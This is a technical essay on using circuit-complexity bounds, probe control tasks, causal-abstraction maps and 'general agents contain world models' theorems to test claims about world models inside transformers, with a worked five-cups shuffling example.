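### What "permitted" is worth as evidence

Altabaa and colleagues tested small networks on 19 tasks, of which the networks learned 8 and failed on 11. TC0 permits all 8 of the learned tasks but also 9 of the others, so knowing that a task is in TC0 barely changes the odds of success, from roughly 8:11 to 8:9. C-RASP permits 6 of the learned tasks and only 1 of the others, which raises the odds to roughly 6:1. The exact odds won't carry over to other tasks, since the sample is small and the researchers chose many of the tasks because the theories disagree about them.

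The difference between TC0 and C-RASP probably matters in other cases too. TC0 includes anything a very broad class of circuits can compute, while a C-RASP program is an actual solution, and a fixed program that works for all input lengths tends to be simple. A proof that a network could hold a certain world model is better evidence that a trained network does hold it if the proof gives a short construction that doesn't need finely tuned weights. The zigzag construction for parity is short, but it needs finely tuned weights, and training didn't find it.

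Even when a construction is simple, a transformer may be able to solve the same task another way. For example, it can predict a planet's next position accurately either by continuing an ellipse or by computing a force. In training, the number of past positions available to the network determined which method it learned, and no one could have predicted this from a theorem about what transformers can compute.

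## How to turn a bound into a test of an interpretability claim

A test of a world-model claim has to rely on theorems that forbid something. Those theorems cover all input lengths at once, while an experiment covers only a few. The cases so far suggest a way to get from one to the other:

1. Write down the state and the rule that updates it, along with the notation of the input. Chess is hard to track when each move gives only two squares, and may be easier in standard notation.
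2. Find the complexity of computing the state. For a message-passing network, find pairs of graphs that 1-WL cannot separate.
3. Check that the theorem's assumptions fit the model.
4. Derive a prediction for inputs of a stated size, and name a result that would refute it.
5. Measure, and repeat the measurement on a similar task that the theorem permits.

The third step is easy to skip. *Theory of Neural Language Models*, a report by Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues on a July 2025 computer science seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany, lists nine properties that can matter: precision, softmax temperature, depth, width, positional encoding, masking, layer normalisation, the type of attention, and the number of written or blank tokens. Any of them may stay fixed or grow with the input, and so may the weights. When someone trains a model on short lists and tests it on long ones, the weights stay fixed.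 If no single set of weights computes a function at every length, no training can make the model generalise to every length.

### The network and the probe as one circuit

For example, someone might claim that a probe can read the order of five cups from a 12-layer transformer after any number of moves *n*. In this example, the moves come from A5, the 60 even shuffles, and Barrington's translation also works for them.

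Merrill and Sabharwal's circuit for a transformer with *d* layers has depth 3 + (9 + 2*s*)*d*, where *s* is the number of levels of gates needed to add *n* numbers. A table with one row for each of the *n*ᶜ possible values of the probed vector can replace the probe, at the cost of three more levels. For 12 layers, the network and probe together have depth

6 + 12(9 + 2*s*) = 114 + 24*s*

whatever the length of the list, and their size is polynomial in *n*. If they always gave the right order, these circuits would solve the word problem of A5. Barrington's translation would then turn them into constant-depth circuits for every problem in NC1, so TC0 would equal NC1.

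The table can hold any function of the vector, so the argument applies to large neural network probes as well as linear ones. It doesn't apply to a probe whose number of steps grows with the length of the list, such as Lee's exact-state layer.

So unless TC0 equals NC1, the probe must be wrong about some lists, and He and colleagues' result implies that its accuracy on random lists falls to chance as *n* grows. To prevent this, the transformer needs more sequential steps for longer lists, through either extra layers or written tokens.

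In 2020, Hahn proved a related limit that doesn't rely on a conjecture. As Barcelo and colleagues recount, it applies to softmax attention with bounded position vectors, provided the feed-forward parts magnify small differences by only a limited factor. Changing one input symbol then changes the output by at most a constant divided by the length of the input. But changing one move always changes the final order of the cups, so a fixed probe has to distinguish the orders by smaller margins as the list grows. A researcher could change a move in the middle of lists of 50, 100 and 200 moves and record how far the probed vector shifts in each. However, the constant depends on the weights and may be so large that the effect appears only on lists far longer than anyone would test.

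### A 12-layer model and five cups

The circuit bound doesn't give a length at which accuracy must drop, so a prediction about specific lengths needs a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. Suppose a researcher trains networks with 12 and 17 layers on random lists of up to 256 moves from A5, then tests a probe on 1,000 new lists at each of several lengths. Guessing would be right 1.7 per cent of the time, and at an accuracy near 95 per cent the standard error would be about 0.7 percentage points.

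| Hypothesis | 12 layers | 17 layers | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network tracks lists of any length | Always right | Always right | A drop at any length |
| It applies one move per layer | Right up to 12 moves | Right up to 17 moves | Correct orders after 30 moves |
| It combines blocks of moves, with the limits that Merrill and Sabharwal measured | 95% up to about 55 moves | 95% up to about 115 moves | A limit that stays the same when layers are added |
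| It applies the true rule but gets one move in a thousand wrong | 95% at 55 moves, 90% at 100, 37% at 1,000 | The same | A sudden drop |
| It can find moves only at positions it saw in training | Right up to about 256 moves | The same | Correct orders after 500 moves |

If the conjecture holds, the theorem rules out the first hypothesis before the experiment starts, so the experiment is needed only to distinguish among the other four. A network that was still perfect after 4,000 moves would not refute the theorem, but it would refute those four as stated. The researcher should then look for a better algorithm, or for a flaw in the data that makes the task easier.

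Four of the five hypotheses predict falling accuracy, so a fall alone doesn't show that depth is the limit. Comparing 12 and 17 layers is more informative, but it needs several training runs per depth, since runs that differ only in data order can learn different algorithms. Prefix patching can then check whether the layers combine blocks.

The researcher should also train the same networks on He and colleagues' two control tasks, addition modulo 60 and a solvable group in which the order of the moves matters. If accuracy at addition also drops near 55 moves, the cause is something addition shares with A5, such as having to find the moves in a long list.

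### What the probe can do by itself

On short lists, the probe itself may do some of the tracking. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure how much a probe can learn on its own by giving each distinct word a random label and training the probe to predict it. The network cannot have learned these labels, so the probe has to learn them itself. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on this control task. For parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as multi-layer probes and more selective.

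For the cups, a control task could assign one of 60 random labels to each of the 3,600 possible pairs of final moves. A probe that can learn those labels could probably also combine two shuffles on its own, since the table of combinations also has 3,600 entries. Its success on lists of two moves would then provide little evidence about what the network computes.

Other controls remove a particular cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether patching in a given hidden state will succeed. Success depends partly on the state's position in the chain of thought, so a probe could score well just by recognising that position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one language model and 0.263 for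 the other, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The same control would suit board games such as Othello, where a probe could estimate how full the board is from the move number alone. A researcher would shuffle the boards among games that have reached the same move and train a second probe on the shuffled data.

Low selectivity is hard to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech, although other tests in the same study suggested that it was unusually selective. The paper suggests that random labels may not isolate the probe's own contribution. If a vector identifies the word, even an arbitrary label attached to that word is easy to recover. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, accordingly treats low selectivity as inconclusive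 about whether the property is present.

Another baseline is to probe an untrained network, as Karvonen did for chess. When the raw input and the activations differ greatly in size, simple probes on each would have very different numbers of adjustable weights, so comparing them would be unfair. For such cases, Li and colleagues, whose definition of a world model requires a simple probe, suggest a random function as the baseline.

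### Maps that fit any algorithm

Interventions raise the same problem when the researcher can freely choose how to read and edit the activations. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables, such as "the order after five moves". An alignment map, which must be reversible, turns a layer's activations into parts, one for each variable. The researcher swaps one part between two runs, maps the result back into activations and lets the network finish. The score, interchange-intervention accuracy, is the share of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's after the same swap.

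*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can pass this test on any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer has some activations that lead to each answer, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers. In effect, the map can then recover the inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and output activations that produce this answer.

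In their experiments, maps also succeeded on networks that cannot do the task. One task gives a sentence about two people and asks which of them receives something from the other. Language models with random weights scored 100 per cent on interchange interventions when the map was nonlinear. For a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly throughout the model's training, while the score of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability.

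That pattern seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this preference. A test that allows only linear maps may miss what a network encodes nonlinearly, as happened with the black and white discs in Othello-GPT. If the test allows any map, a perfect score may come from the map rather than the network.

Testing on new kinds of input helps show whether the map is doing the tracking itself. The map scored low on test sentences with names that had not appeared during fitting. For the cups, longer lists could serve the same purpose. A map with a fixed number of layers cannot do the tracking at every length, so if it did the tracking on short lists, its score should fall on longer ones, perhaps while the network's answers are still right.

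### Right answers without a readable state

A network can also solve a task perfectly while probes fail to find the state that a person would use. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, trained three four-layer transformers on an arithmetic problem with four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each from 0 to 15:

*z*₂ = (*a* + *b* + *c*) mod 16

*z*₃ = (5*z*₂ + *d*) mod 16

answer = *z*₃ mod 8

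The training data contained only the answers. All three networks got every test answer right. Belay then trained linear probes at 20 combinations of layer and position in one of the networks. The best probe for *z*₂ was right 23.80 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing.

The arithmetic explains part of this result. The answer equals (5(*a* + *b* + *c*) + *d*) mod 8, so a network can compute it without distinguishing *z*₂ = 4 from *z*₂ = 12. The best probe for *z*₂ mod 8 was right in 45.54 per cent of cases. Guessing between the two values of *z*₂ that match each remainder would halve that to 22.8 per cent, close to the score for *z*₂ itself.

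Even 45.54 per cent is low for something the answer depends on, but a linear probe can miss information that the network holds. Suppose the network stores the plain sum *a* + *b* + *c* along one direction. The value *z*₂ = 3 then corresponds to sums of 3, 19 and 35. A linear classifier that reads a single number can assign each class only one interval, so it cannot pick out just those three sums. Belay therefore concludes only that these probes did not find the state at these locations.

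A second experiment in the same study shows how an intervention can fail to reveal a state that the network uses. Belay built other transformers so that every answer had to pass through *z*₂ and then *z*₃. Adding 8 to *z*₂ changed *z*₃ as predicted but did not change the answer. A researcher who looked only at the answer would have wrongly concluded that the network did not use *z*₂.

### A theorem that rules a model in

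*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that good performance implies the existence of a model. This is the opposite direction from the expressivity bounds. The proof assumes an agent that sees the current state of its world, receives a goal and always picks the same action in the same circumstances. It also assumes that the world has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that its transition probabilities never change.

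The proof uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose the lift's "up" button works only some of the time. Pressing "up" first wins if the button works at most *k* times in the next 100 attempts, and pressing "down" first wins if it works more than *k* times. If the true probability is 0.7, a capable agent bets on more than *k* successes when *k* is 50 and on at most *k* when *k* is 90. The value of *k* at which it changes its bet reveals the probability, so anyone who can query the agent can reconstruct the transition rules without looking inside it.

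Let *P* be the true probability of a transition, *n* the largest number of successive sub-goals in a goal, and δ the agent's greatest shortfall from the best possible success rate, as a share of that rate. The error of the reconstructed probability is then at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.7, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07. For *P* = 0.01 it is about 0.015, which is larger than *P*, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about rare events.

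Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The reconstructed models were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank with *n* roughly as the formula predicts. But they prove that the behaviour of agents whose goals reach only one step ahead gives no information about the transition probabilities.

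Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act at random or see only part of the world. With random actions, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin for its first move always achieves at least half the best possible rate. The extension holds even for an agent that sees nothing. Such an agent only needs to know which bet is better, because the goals have no deadline and, after placing its bet, it can press buttons at random until it has made enough attempts. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state, and may fail if slow success counts for less.

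The blind agent shows how much the result depends on the choice of goals. These goals are close to questions about the transition probabilities, so an agent that does well on all of them must have the answers. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) drops the requirement that the agent do well on all these goals. It measures how much a policy that is optimal for only one reward reveals about the environment, which is generally less than the whole environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent is not reliably competent at its goals, its behaviour can also fit a world with different transition rules. The paper proposes certifying only the transitions on which the agent is nearly optimal, such as bottlenecks that many plans pass through.

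The theorem doesn't cover most of the networks in the earlier cases. The taxi networks receive a destination, but no one trained them on either-or goals with many stages. Even for an agent that qualifies, the theorem shows only that its behaviour determines the transition rules. As Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. They also see a risk of circularity in intervention tests, since expecting an agent to respond sensibly to an edited state already assumes that it has a causal model.

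### How little a failure proves

After stating the circuit bound for five cups, Lee warns that it "does not establish the cause of errors on finite test inputs". Lee's data support the warning. The larger Qwen model could rarely combine even two shuffles and typically gave the latest shuffle alone as its answer. When it wrote out its reasoning, it got 96 of 100 right.

With written reasoning, the same model was right on every list of 8, 16 and 32 events. It got all the steps right in 23 of 25 lists at 64 events, 6 of 8 at 128 and 1 of 4 at 256. The bound doesn't explain this decline, even though a depth limit would produce a similar curve, because the bound doesn't apply when the model can write as many steps as there are events. The output limit doesn't explain it either, because no run reached it.

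Training can also cause failures that depth doesn't explain. Barcelo and colleagues describe a transformer trained on two easy languages together, one made of repeated strings and one made of doubled letters. It took about eight times as long to learn the first language as it did when trained on that language alone. When the network was trained on the first language before the combination, it learned the combination much faster, so it had been capable of learning both.

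The theorem also has little bearing on most published interpretability results. The Dagstuhl group on interpretability noted that researchers usually test an explanation of a model's circuit on prompts very similar to the one they started from, often built from the same template. A theorem about all inputs cannot refute such a local claim. The group discussed how to define local explanations formally, which would at least specify which inputs a claim covers.

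The group also considered using theory to describe models directly. Some idealised transformers are exactly equivalent to restricted finite automata, so in principle one could convert a network into an automaton to check whether the network always follows a given rule, or whether two networks always agree. But with the known methods, the automaton's size grows faster than exponentially with the precision and the number of layers. One alternative is to simplify the network first, for example by removing attention heads or neurons. If the network's scores for "yes" and "no" are always clearly separated, small changes to its weights don't change any answer, and an explanation of the simplified network's answers then also holds for the original.
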